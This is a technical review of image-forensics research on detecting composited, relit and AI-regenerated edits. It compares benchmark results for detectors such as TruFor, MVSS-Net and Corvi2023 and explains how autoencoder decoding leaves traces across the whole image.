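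VSDiffusion was tested on 750 pictures for which the correct shadow was known. In 500 of these, another object in the background had a visible shadow that the model could use as a reference. VSDiffusion's predicted shadow masks missed 36% of the true shadow's area in these pictures, compared with 42% for GPSDiffusion, the best earlier method. This advantage nearly disappeared in the 250 pictures without a reference shadow, where VSDiffusion missed 37% and GPSDiffusion missed 38%. The direction of the light is hardest to infer in those scenes.

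These scores don't measure how often a shadow test would catch the result. A shadow that is too narrow but has its tip in the right place would pass the wedge test, while a shadow of the right size that points the wrong way could fail it, though both would miss part of the true area. The model also works at only 256 by 256 pixels, so one of its pixels spans the width of 16 in a photo 4,096 pixels wide. Its shadows can be too pale, which Li and Zhang attribute to missing information about the object's material.

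### One model for the whole shot

Some tools combine all these steps. *FreeCHROMA* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a video model that takes a filmed performance, its matte and one to three pictures of the desired setting, which don't have to match the camera angle. The model generates a moving background and adapts the actor's lighting to it in the same pass.

Wu and colleagues made the training examples from ordinary videos by cutting out the people and altering the lighting on them. They trained the model to restore the original video, so it had to learn to correct the light instead of copying the altered people. They report better harmonisation than earlier tools on 1,000 test cases, as judged by a vision-language model. Such judges sometimes preferred wrong lighting to the real photo in the lamp-switching test by Küchler and colleagues, so Wu and colleagues' result is weak evidence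 that the light is physically correct.

A real person gave the performance, but the output is the video equivalent of a regenerated edit, so it has no join between two cameras' footage for forensic analysis to detect.

### What forensics could detect in 2016

Before most of these tools existed, Schetinger, Iuliani and colleagues (2016), in *Digital Image Forensics vs. Image Composition*, surveyed compositing techniques and asked which ones forensic methods could expose. They proposed a scale for what an analyst can establish:

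| Level | Finding |
|---|---|
| FD0 | No evidence of alteration |
| FD1 | Something changed after capture, but the place and kind of change are unknown |
| FD2 | The place is known |
| FD3 | The place and the kind of change are known |
| FD4 | The particular technique or tool is known too |

A missing sensor pattern in one area gives FD2 at best, because it shows where the picture changed but not how. An impossible shadow can give FD3, since it suggests that someone inserted the object. The survey describes FD4 as very hard to reach, partly because companies don't publish how their editing tools work.

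Schetinger and colleagues then examined 79 pictures made with nine kinds of technique. They looked for compression errors, double JPEG compression, noise, and the demosaicing pattern, which arises because each point on a camera's sensor records only one colour and the camera calculates the other two from neighbouring points. They called a result "identifiable" if a trace revealed the editing, and "plausible" if there were signs of editing but no clear identification.

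| Technique | Demosaicing | Double JPEG | Compression errors | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting out with a soft matte | Identifiable | Plausible | Plausible | Not identifiable |
| Seamless cloning | Plausible | Identifiable | Plausible | Plausible |
| Adjusting an insert's lighting | Not tested | Identifiable | Plausible | Plausible |
| Inserting a rendered object | Indecisive | Not identifiable | Identifiable | Identifiable |
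| Removing a soft shadow | Not tested | Indecisive | Not identifiable | Identifiable |

Most of the techniques left at least one identifiable trace, and the survey concluded that forensics already had the basic tools to detect most forgeries. It based this judgement about what was possible on small groups of pictures with different histories, and gave no detection or false alarm rates.

The survey found almost no difference between detecting a soft matte and detecting an ordinary cut-out. Tahir and Bal's results at the original size agree, but their results after resizing show that this finding holds only if the low-level traces survive. According to the survey, a rendered object should also stand out because it never passed through a camera. For instance, one object's artificial shadow had visibly different noise from the real shadows nearby. That contrast requires an untouched background,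 but a tool such as FreeCHROMA now alters the background too.

Schetinger and colleagues worried most about seamless cloning, which recalculates an insert's colours so that they blend into the background at the border. They thought shadows and geometry would be the safest evidence for detecting it. Relighting and shadow tools now alter that evidence, but their errors, as measured in 2026, are large enough that the evidence still has some value.

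### Detectors tested on mixed images

Uluirmak and Kurban (2026) provide the most direct test in *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement*. They took 2,485 photos with one main subject and replaced each background in several ways. In one version, they pasted the subject into another real photo. In a second, they also used a network called PCT-Net to harmonise the colours. In a third, a diffusion model called IC-Light relit the subject and generated a matching background.

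They also made a control for each version by applying similar processing to the photo without changing what it showed. For example, the control for harmonisation was the original photo passed through PCT-Net. All versions of a photo had the same file format and JPEG quality. The table gives the AUC for telling edited pictures from their controls, so a detector that reacts only to the processing should score about 50%.

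| Detector | Pasted | Pasted and harmonised | Relit, with a generated background |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruFor | 91.4% | 88.6% | 48.3% |
| Mesorch | 89.2% | 85.3% | 78.1% |
| MVSS-Net | 63.4% | 60.9% | 80.0% |
| Mesorch, retrained | 98.6% | 98.3% | 98.6% |
| MVSS-Net, retrained | 96.4% | 95.3% | 98.6% |

Harmonisation lowered the scores by only 3 to 4 points before retraining, which fits the idea that these detectors rely mainly on the seam and the noise. The relit pictures are harder to interpret. In their control, the background had passed through an autoencoder and the subject was restored from the original photo, so the control contained a seam and the relit picture may not have. A detector that relies on seams could score the control as more likely to be edited, which may be why TruFor did no better than guessing. The background was also new, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of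 relighting.

The scores also don't show a serious problem with false alarms. At the cut-off that Uluirmak and Kurban chose using separate validation pictures, TruFor flagged 93.5% of manipulated pictures but also 81.9% of untouched originals. Retrained Mesorch flagged 87.9% of manipulated pictures and 5.5% of originals. That is a great improvement, but the harmonisation and relighting tools were the same in training and testing. The only unfamiliar tools in the test were three background generators.

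Without retraining, the localisers tended to mark the subject and leave the replaced background unmarked. This is reasonable for a composite, because the subject is the part that came from elsewhere. An investigator could still misread the result as evidence that the person, rather than the background, is fake.

*The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (2026) suggests why cleaning the edge matters. In one experiment, researchers changed only the brightness of a real face and blended the face back into its photo. With a hard edge, a face-forgery detector called GenD-PE had an AUC above 96% even when the brightness change was only 10%. With a soft edge, the change had to be about 60% for the detector to do as well. GenD-PE was far more sensitive to the border than to the mismatched light, although another detector, FS-VFM, reacted less to both.

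No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure detectors on photographed subjects that have gone through learned keying, relighting and shadow generation together. *GIFTBench* (2026) puts classical composites and diffusion-model edits in separate classes, and a photographed actor relit by a model doesn't fit neatly into either. Uluirmak and Kurban's pictures include no green-screen footage, learned keying or generated shadows, and some have obvious lighting or perspective errors.

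## Traces a generator leaves across the whole image

When a model edits an image by regenerating all of it, one decoder produces every pixel, so a forgery localiser can find little contrast between edited and unedited areas. But the decoder also alters the picture in a characteristic way that a detector can learn to recognise anywhere in the frame. This trace has replaced the seam as the main signal for detecting regenerated edits. However, it shows only that a model processed the picture, which may look almost exactly as it did before.

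### How the autoencoder removes noise

Every camera photo contains fine random noise. Nebioglu and colleagues explain why a photo loses this noise when it passes through an autoencoder.

The encoder doesn't have room to store a photo's noise, the random error in each pixel. Stable Diffusion 1.4 compresses a 512 by 512 pixel photo, which has 786,432 colour values, into 16,384 numbers. That is enough to represent a brick wall, but not the noise in each pixel. Photos of the same bricks with different noise therefore get nearly the same code, z.

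The decoder turns that code into a single picture. It is trained to minimise the squared difference between its output and the original photo, and the picture that does this best on average is the mean of all the photos that share the code. Averaging keeps the bricks but cancels out the noise, because the noise is random.

A standard rule of statistics, the law of total variance, describes the loss:

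Var(x) = Var(E[x | z]) + E[Var(x | z)]

Here x is the photo and E[x | z] is the mean of the photos with code z. The decoder's output contains the variation that the code records, Var(E[x | z]), but not the variation among photos with the same code, E[Var(x | z)], which includes the noise.

Most of the loss is in the finest detail. Suppose the noise has a variance of 4 at every scale, while the scene has a variance of 400 in its coarse patterns and 1 in its finest ones. The photo's total variance is then 404 in the coarse patterns and 5 in the finest. If the decoder keeps the scene and drops the noise, the coarse patterns lose about 1% of their variance and the finest lose 80%. The picture therefore loses high-frequency energy, even where nobody edited it.

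The argument assumes that the code stores nothing about the noise and that the squared difference dominates training. Modern autoencoders are also trained for other goals, such as realistic texture, so the argument holds only approximately. Wang and colleagues, whose detector measures local energy, reach the same conclusion by assuming that the autoencoder acts as a smoothing filter for small disturbances.

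More convincing evidence comes from measurements by Nebioglu and colleagues, who passed photos through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 without editing them. This alone reproduced 97% of the change that inpainting makes to the background's frequencies, and the diffusion steps added less than 2%. In a typical regenerated edit, 43% of the total change in pixel values was outside the edited region.

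The autoencoder also destroys the sensor pattern that links a photo to its camera. Nebioglu and colleagues conclude that tests of this pattern work on regenerated edits and fail on pasted-back ones, whose background still has it. That is true of tests that give the whole photo one score. But the pattern can help an analyst locate the edited region only in a pasted-back edit, where a large enough gap in the pattern shows where the edit is. In a regenerated edit, the pattern is missing everywhere.

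### Separating content, background and join

A regenerated edit differs from the original photo in both its new content and its background, which has passed through the model's decoder. To find out whether detectors respond to the new content or the background, Nebioglu and colleagues collected 30,000 photos of faces, streets, rooms and other scenes and had three models inpaint them. They saved each edit twice with identical JPEG compression, once as the model's full output and once with only the edited region pasted into the original photo. The median edit covered about 4% of the picture.

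They then made more versions that varied the content, the background and the join separately. This table shows how often Corvi2023, a detector that relies on frequency patterns, classified each version as fake.

| Version | Generated content | Decoded background | Join | Called fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched photo | No | No | No | 1% |
| Photo passed through the autoencoder | No | Yes | No | 91% |
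| Real content on a decoded background | No | Yes | Yes | 88% |
| Regenerated edit | Yes | Yes | No | 89% |
| Generated content on the original background (pasted-back edit) | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Edit by RePaint, a model without an autoencoder | Yes | No | No | 10% |

Replacing all the generated content with the real content lowered the rate by only one point, from 89% to 88%. Restoring the original background lowered it by 78 points. The detector was therefore responding to the background, which the edits were not meant to change.

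The join can't explain the result. Real content on a decoded background and a pasted-back edit both have a join, yet the rate was 88% for the first and 11% for the second. RePaint preserves the background without pasting, and its edits were no easier to detect than pasted-back ones. Nebioglu and colleagues also compared seven ways of joining the patch to the photo, some sharp and some soft, and accuracy stayed between 53% and 62%.

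The generated patch contains some evidence. Corvi2023 was about 75% accurate when given only the patch, regardless of the kind of edit, and 95% accurate when given only the background of a regenerated edit. Such detectors normally learn from fully generated images, in which every pixel has come out of a decoder, so their training does not force them to distinguish pixels that were merely decoded from content the model invented.

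Other detectors showed the same pattern to different degrees. The table gives their accuracy when half the pictures were real.

| Detector | Regenerated edits | Pasted-back edits |
|---|---|---|
| Corvi2023 | 94.2% | 55.4% |
| DDA | 97.6% | 58.4% |
| B-Free | 97.4% | 81.1% |
| Hive Moderation (commercial) | 91.4% | 54.8% |
| Sightengine (commercial) | 92.6% | 55.5% |

B-Free learned from inpainted versions of real photos, which may be why it did better. It caught only 56% of the pasted-back edits that covered no more than a fifth of the picture, but it wrongly flagged only about 3% of real photos. Nebioglu and colleagues describe the 56% as chance, but a detector that guessed would flag edited and real photos at the same rate, so B-Free still recognises something in many small edits.

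Retraining helped only a little. The best of four networks trained on pasted-back edits reached 75% accuracy, and in a separate experiment ten times as much training data added 7.5 points.

A detector like Corvi2023 will usually flag a genuine photo that has been through an autoencoder. A positive result is therefore evidence of processing, and an investigator needs other evidence to conclude that someone changed the content.

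Better autoencoders may weaken the trace. FLUX.1 stores 16 numbers for each cell of its code, compared with four in Stable Diffusion 1.4, so it can keep more of the photo's detail. Corvi2023's accuracy on regenerated edits was 95% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 92% for Stable Diffusion XL and 88% for FLUX.1 Fill. Accuracy was lower for models that changed the background less, although three models are too few to establish a rule.

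### What people notice

People also recognised fewer edits when the original background was pasted back. Nebioglu and colleagues asked 153 people from ten countries to look at 20 pictures each and decide whether each was real or AI-edited. They recognised 63.8% of the regenerated edits and 56.2% of the pasted-back ones. They were right about 71.6% of the real photos.

Participants did better than Nebioglu and colleagues suggest when they describe the 56.2% detection rate for pasted-back edits as close to guessing. Participants called 28.4% of real photos edited, so if they couldn't tell the difference, they would have called about 28% of the edited pictures edited too. With equal numbers of real and edited pictures, their overall accuracy would be 67.7% for regenerated edits and 63.9% for pasted-back ones, which is poor but better than the 50% expected from guessing.

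Faces account for most of the difference between regenerated and pasted-back edits. When the requested edit didn't involve the faces in the picture, people recognised 70.6% of regenerated edits and 55.1% of pasted-back ones. The figures were 61.7% and 56.5% in street scenes with signs and lettering, and 57.9% and 57.3% in rooms without people. The decoder redraws a face even if the user asked for a change elsewhere, as it did in the portrait with the added skis, and people are good at noticing small errors in faces but much less likely to notice that a bookshelf has lost some texture.

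### Small edits and large ones

A detector that gives one score to a whole picture might also miss an edit because the edit is small. Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* with three networks they had trained only on real photos and fully generated pictures. The test pictures were about 337,000 inpainted images and 31,000 real ones from three collections. DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network they adapted to the task, did best.

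All three networks performed near chance when the edited region covered less than 5% of the picture. They did considerably better when it covered more than 20%. At about 65%, DINOv3 did as well as it did on fully generated pictures.

DINOv3's AUC therefore varied widely between collections. It was 86% on BR-Gen, where many edits cover large areas, 69% on the 2024 TGIF collection and 52% on TGIF2. It was 43% on Firefly edits and between 41% and 45% on FLUX.1 edits, so DINOv3 tended to score these edits as more likely to be real than the real photos. It was 88% on edits by LaMa, an older inpainting network. But the average LaMa edit covered 56% of the picture, compared with 5.5% for the average Firefly or FLUX.1 edit, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the difference comes from the generator.

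Detection also depended on whether the software regenerated the whole picture. On the regenerated edits in TGIF, DINOv3 reached 96% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 92% for Stable Diffusion XL, far above its 69% on the whole collection. These figures are a better guide than the overall comparison by Pandolfini and colleagues, which shows the opposite pattern, with 60% for "full regeneration" and 71% for masked inpainting. They seem to have sorted the pictures by generator, and they class Firefly as a regenerating tool although all of Firefly's edits in these collections are pasted back into the original pictures.

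JPEG compression made little difference, lowering DINOv3's overall AUC from 68% to 66% at quality 60. Pandolfini and colleagues had trained the networks on repeatedly compressed pictures. They also shrank every picture to the network's input size, which removes much of the fine detail that compression would damage. Shrinking may also have removed some of the decoder's trace, which could partly explain why the networks did so badly on FLUX.1, whose regenerated edits Corvi2023 usually caught.

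### One trace for each decoder

Different decoders can leave different traces. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) measured this by passing pictures through an autoencoder and checking how much they changed. A generated picture has already come out of a decoder, so a second pass through the same autoencoder changes it very little. A camera photo changes more because it contains detail that the decoder can't reproduce.

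The score for a picture v is

s = −log(1 − cos(φ(v), φ(R(v))))

R(v) is the picture after the extra pass, φ is a list of numbers DINOv3 uses to describe a picture, and cos measures how similar the two lists are, with 1 meaning that they point in the same direction. A similarity of 0.99 gives a score of 4.6, while 0.97, which is three times as far from 1, gives 3.5. A higher score suggests that the picture was generated.

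This test caught between 94% and 100% of the output of four Stable Diffusion models, at a false alarm rate of 5%, when it used the decoder that had made the pictures. It caught between 7% and 42% when it used a nearly identical version of that decoder. An analyst would need the exact version of the decoder, and companies with closed editors don't publish theirs. The test pictures were generated in full, so the figures don't show how well the method works on edits. In principle it should work on edits that regenerate the picture, since those come out of a decoder too.

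Pandey also trained a detector without any generated pictures. It learned from 5,000 real photos, copies of them passed through an autoencoder, and blurred copies labeled as real, which taught it not to treat every soft photo as fake. It caught 87.5% of the generated pictures in GenImage, a standard collection, again with 5% false alarms. Resizing a picture once and saving it again as a JPEG, or blurring it slightly, lowered Pandey's detection rates by 19 to 27 points.

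Only some detectors respond to this trace. Corvi2023 flagged 91% of real photos that had passed through an autoencoder, while simple classifiers that Pandey trained on generated pictures flagged only 15% to 25%. Some high scores may also have nothing to do with generation. In Chameleon, a collection of pictures from the web, every real photo is 500 pixels wide but only one of the 11,170 generated pictures is, so a program could tell the two groups apart by width alone.

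### What detectors learn from Nano-Banana

Nguyen and colleagues assembled 253,000 edits made by Google's Nano-Banana and 171,000 authentic photos to study how to detect instruction-based edits. They matched the edits and photos in size, file format and compression as closely as they could, then tested published detectors on 1,950 of each.

No released detector reached an AUC of 60%. SIDA-7B, a vision-language model built for forensics, scored highest at 58.0%, while TruFor scored 47.3% and MVSS-Net 43.4%. But after training on 10,000 of the Nano-Banana edits, TruFor reached 99.1% and MVSS-Net 100.0%. A small vision-language model that Nguyen and colleagues trained to give a verdict and draw boxes around the edited regions reached 93.1%.

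This last model seemed not to be responding to the edits themselves. For 65% of the edits it caught, it drew its box around the entire picture. It was also almost as good at catching edits with no visible evidence as it was at catching the others.

Nguyen and colleagues made several versions of each of 630 edits, with identical resizing and compression. In one version, they undid the edit by putting the original content back into Nano-Banana's output. In another, they placed only the edited patch in the original photo. As a control for the join, they replaced the same region of the original photo with a copy that had gone through the same processing as the edit. The table gives the AUC for telling each version from the original photo.

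| Version | TruFor | MVSS-Net | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full edit | 96.4% | 100.0% | 88.0% |
| Edit undone | 82.4% | 98.5% | 69.9% |
| Edited patch alone | 71.9% | 92.1% | 63.8% |
| Seam control | 49.0% | 50.7% | 53.2% |

All three found the undone edit more easily than the patch, even though the patch contains all the new content and the undone edit shows nothing false. Area probably contributes, because most edits cover less than half of the picture, so undoing them leaves more of Nano-Banana's pixels than the patch contains. But a detector that looked for changed content would find nothing in an undone edit. The scores for the patch are also well above 50%, so Nano-Banana's texture is detectable there too. The seam control is at chance, so the join does not explain these results.

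The localisers' maps of suspicious pixels provide further evidence. The retrained TruFor marked 17% of the pixels that were far from the edit and hadn't visibly changed, while the released version marked 7%.

Missing noise alone doesn't explain what these detectors learned. After the matched processing, the share of high-frequency energy separated Nano-Banana's edits from photos with an AUC of only 53%, compared with 70% for DALL·E 2's edits, so Nano-Banana's trace must be subtler. Nguyen and colleagues found that the area outside the edit was smoother than the source photo in 99.2% of the DALL·E 2 edits they checked, although that editor was supposed to change only the area inside a mask.

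### Other editors

Nguyen and colleagues then gave the same photos and instructions to Nano-Banana and to another editor, Qwen-Image-Edit. PIM, the third localiser in this table, was also trained on the Nano-Banana edits.

| Retrained localiser | Nano-Banana edits | Qwen-Image-Edit edits |
|---|---|---|
| TruFor | 94.1% | 41.2% |
| MVSS-Net | 100.0% | 69.0% |
| PIM | 93.2% | 70.3% |

On 4,893 edits by 18 further models, the retrained localisers scored between 45% and 60% overall. The one clear exception was MVSS-Net's 84.6% on Nano Banana Pro, a later model from the same family, but even there it caught only 18% of the edits at its normal cut-off.

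A detector's high score on one editor is therefore very weak evidence that it will work on a picture of unknown origin. By contrast, the retrained detectors did nearly as well on types of edit that weren't in their training data, as long as Nano-Banana had made the edits. They even detected its changes of artistic style, though they had been trained only on edits to part of a picture, such as an object, a person, some text or the background.

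Nguyen and colleagues tried two remedies. They added 3,000 undone edits, labelled authentic, to the vision-language model's training data, but the model still distinguished undone edits from original photos with an AUC of 69%. They also added edits by seven other models to a similar detector's training data. Its AUC on unseen editors rose by about 4 or 5 points, to no more than 63%.

### Could the trace be a watermark?

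Google puts an invisible watermark called SynthID into Nano-Banana's pictures. The retrained detectors may have learned to detect this watermark instead of, or as well as, the effects of regeneration. MVSS-Net's success on Nano Banana Pro fits both explanations, because Nano Banana Pro uses the same watermark and belongs to the same model family as Nano-Banana.

Watermarks like SynthID are meant to survive ordinary processing, so Nguyen and colleagues checked whether the trace does too. They shrank the undone edits to a quarter of their width and height. TruFor's AUC fell from 82.4% to 50.9%, which suggests the detector relies on fine texture rather than a robust watermark. MVSS-Net still scored 91.4%, so it could still be detecting a watermark. The researchers couldn't decode SynthID to check whether it had survived.

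They also trained both localisers on 450 edits made by Qwen-Image-Edit with code that adds no watermark. Each then recognised new edits by that model with an AUC of 80.4%. On undone edits, TruFor scored 63.4% and MVSS-Net 61.2%, while the seam control stayed near 50%. An editing model can therefore leave a trace across the whole picture without a watermark. SynthID may strengthen Nano-Banana's trace, but these experiments can't show by how much.

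### Finding the edit in a decoded frame

A trace that covers the whole image can't by itself show which part is new. A localiser has to distinguish real content that a decoder has redrawn from new content that a model generated. *DiffusionPrint* (Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos, 2026) trains a network to make this distinction in regenerated edits.

The researchers trained the network on patches of 64 by 64 pixels. For a real photo, they took a patch outside the mask and the same patch after each of three models had decoded the photo. They trained the network to describe all four versions similarly, so that it would learn to ignore the decoder's effect. For a generated picture, they had the same model inpaint part of it again and paired the old patch with the new one. These patches usually differ a little in content but share the model's fingerprint, so the network had to learn the fingerprint.

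The training penalty for each patch is

L = −log[ exp(p/τ) / (exp(p/τ) + Σ exp(qⱼ/τ)) ]

Here p is the patch's similarity to its partner, and each qⱼ is the patch's similarity to a patch of the opposite kind. The constant τ, set to 0.07, makes the penalty sensitive to small differences. The penalty is low when the patch is much more similar to its partner than to the patches of the opposite kind. Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos used the 512 most similar patches of the opposite kind for each patch, so the network had to separate real and generated patches that look alike.

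They then replaced TruFor's usual noise analysis with this network and trained both versions on regenerated edits with object-shaped masks. The table gives the F1 scores on random masks, which neither version had trained on.

| Generator | TruFor with its usual noise analysis | TruFor with DiffusionPrint |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| FLUX.1 schnell | 0.62 | 0.85 |
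| FLUX.1 dev | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | 0.59 | 0.74 |

Outlining the most likely object can't explain the improvement on random masks. But the fingerprint hardly helps with Stable Diffusion 2.1, and in one failure that Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos show, TruFor marks a prominent untouched object and misses the edit.

A version of DiffusionPrint trained without FLUX.1 pictures still helped TruFor, which scored between 0.68 and 0.77 on the random FLUX.1 masks. This suggests that the models share some features. However, TruFor itself was trained on FLUX.1 edits, so this isn't a test on a completely unfamiliar generator.

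For edits made without a mask, content may matter more. *PromptForge-350k* reports an average F1 of 0.75 for a localiser trained on such edits, and Nano-Banana was the hardest of its four editors. In its tests, MVSS-Net and TruFor did worse than some other localisers, though they try harder to ignore what a picture shows. The paper argues that odd content is a useful clue in these edits. In one pair of edits by Zhuang and colleagues, for example, ObjectFormer had an IoU of 0.88 on the strange replacement and 0.45 on the plausible one.

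### Detectors that write explanations

A score alone gives an investigator nothing to check, so some researchers have trained vision-language models to explain their verdicts. For *AIGI-Holmes*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2025) used 65,000 images with explanations that four large models had written and cross-checked. The explanations mention faults such as extra fingers, impossible physics and unnatural texture. The researchers warn that a model trained this way may copy the form of an explanation without understanding the fault. To counter this, they also trained their detector to prefer better explanations, including some that people had corrected, to worse ones.

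*ClueAegis* (Cao, Chu and colleagues, 2026) divides the task into 12 kinds of evidence, including light, shadows, lettering, anatomy and frequency patterns. Its detector first chooses the most promising kind for a picture, then applies tools suited to that kind. It averaged 99.01% accuracy on the researchers' own benchmark and scored lowest, about 95%, on region analysis and transformation consistency.

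That average should be read with caution because the detector was trained on 96,000 images from the same benchmark. In the final stage of training, it was rewarded for a correct verdict, the expected kind of evidence and the right format. None of these rewards depended on whether the fault it described was in the picture.

Nguyen and colleagues found that writing an explanation can make detection worse. They trained several versions of their vision-language model on the same edits and photos. The AUCs below are for the 13 types of edit in the training set.

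| What the model writes | AUC |
|---|---|
| Verdict and boxes | 93.1% |
| Explanation, then verdict | 53.1% |
| Verdict, then explanation | 65.3% |
| Verdict, then explanation, with more weight on the verdict in training | 87.2% |

When the explanation comes first, its opening sentence largely determines the verdict. In the training examples, explanations of edits point to a suspicious region, while those of genuine photos usually don't. When the model's first claim pointed to a region, the model called the picture edited 96.5% of the time. But it began this way for only 19.8% of the edits, so it missed most of them. The trace across the whole picture, which the verdict-only versions use successfully, is also hard to describe as a visible fault in one place.

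The explanation does influence the verdict. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the region the model had cited and ran it again, its verdict changed to authentic for 76.6% of the edits, compared with 36.9% when they removed a random region of the same shape. But the results were similar for genuine photos that the model had wrongly classified as edited, at 67.6% and 36.6%. The model can base its verdict on the region it cites even when nothing is wrong there.

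When the researchers replaced the model's explanation with one it had written for a genuine photo, the model called every picture authentic. Saving the edited pictures again also reversed 16.7% of its verdicts, even though this changed each pixel by an average of only 0.05 brightness levels.
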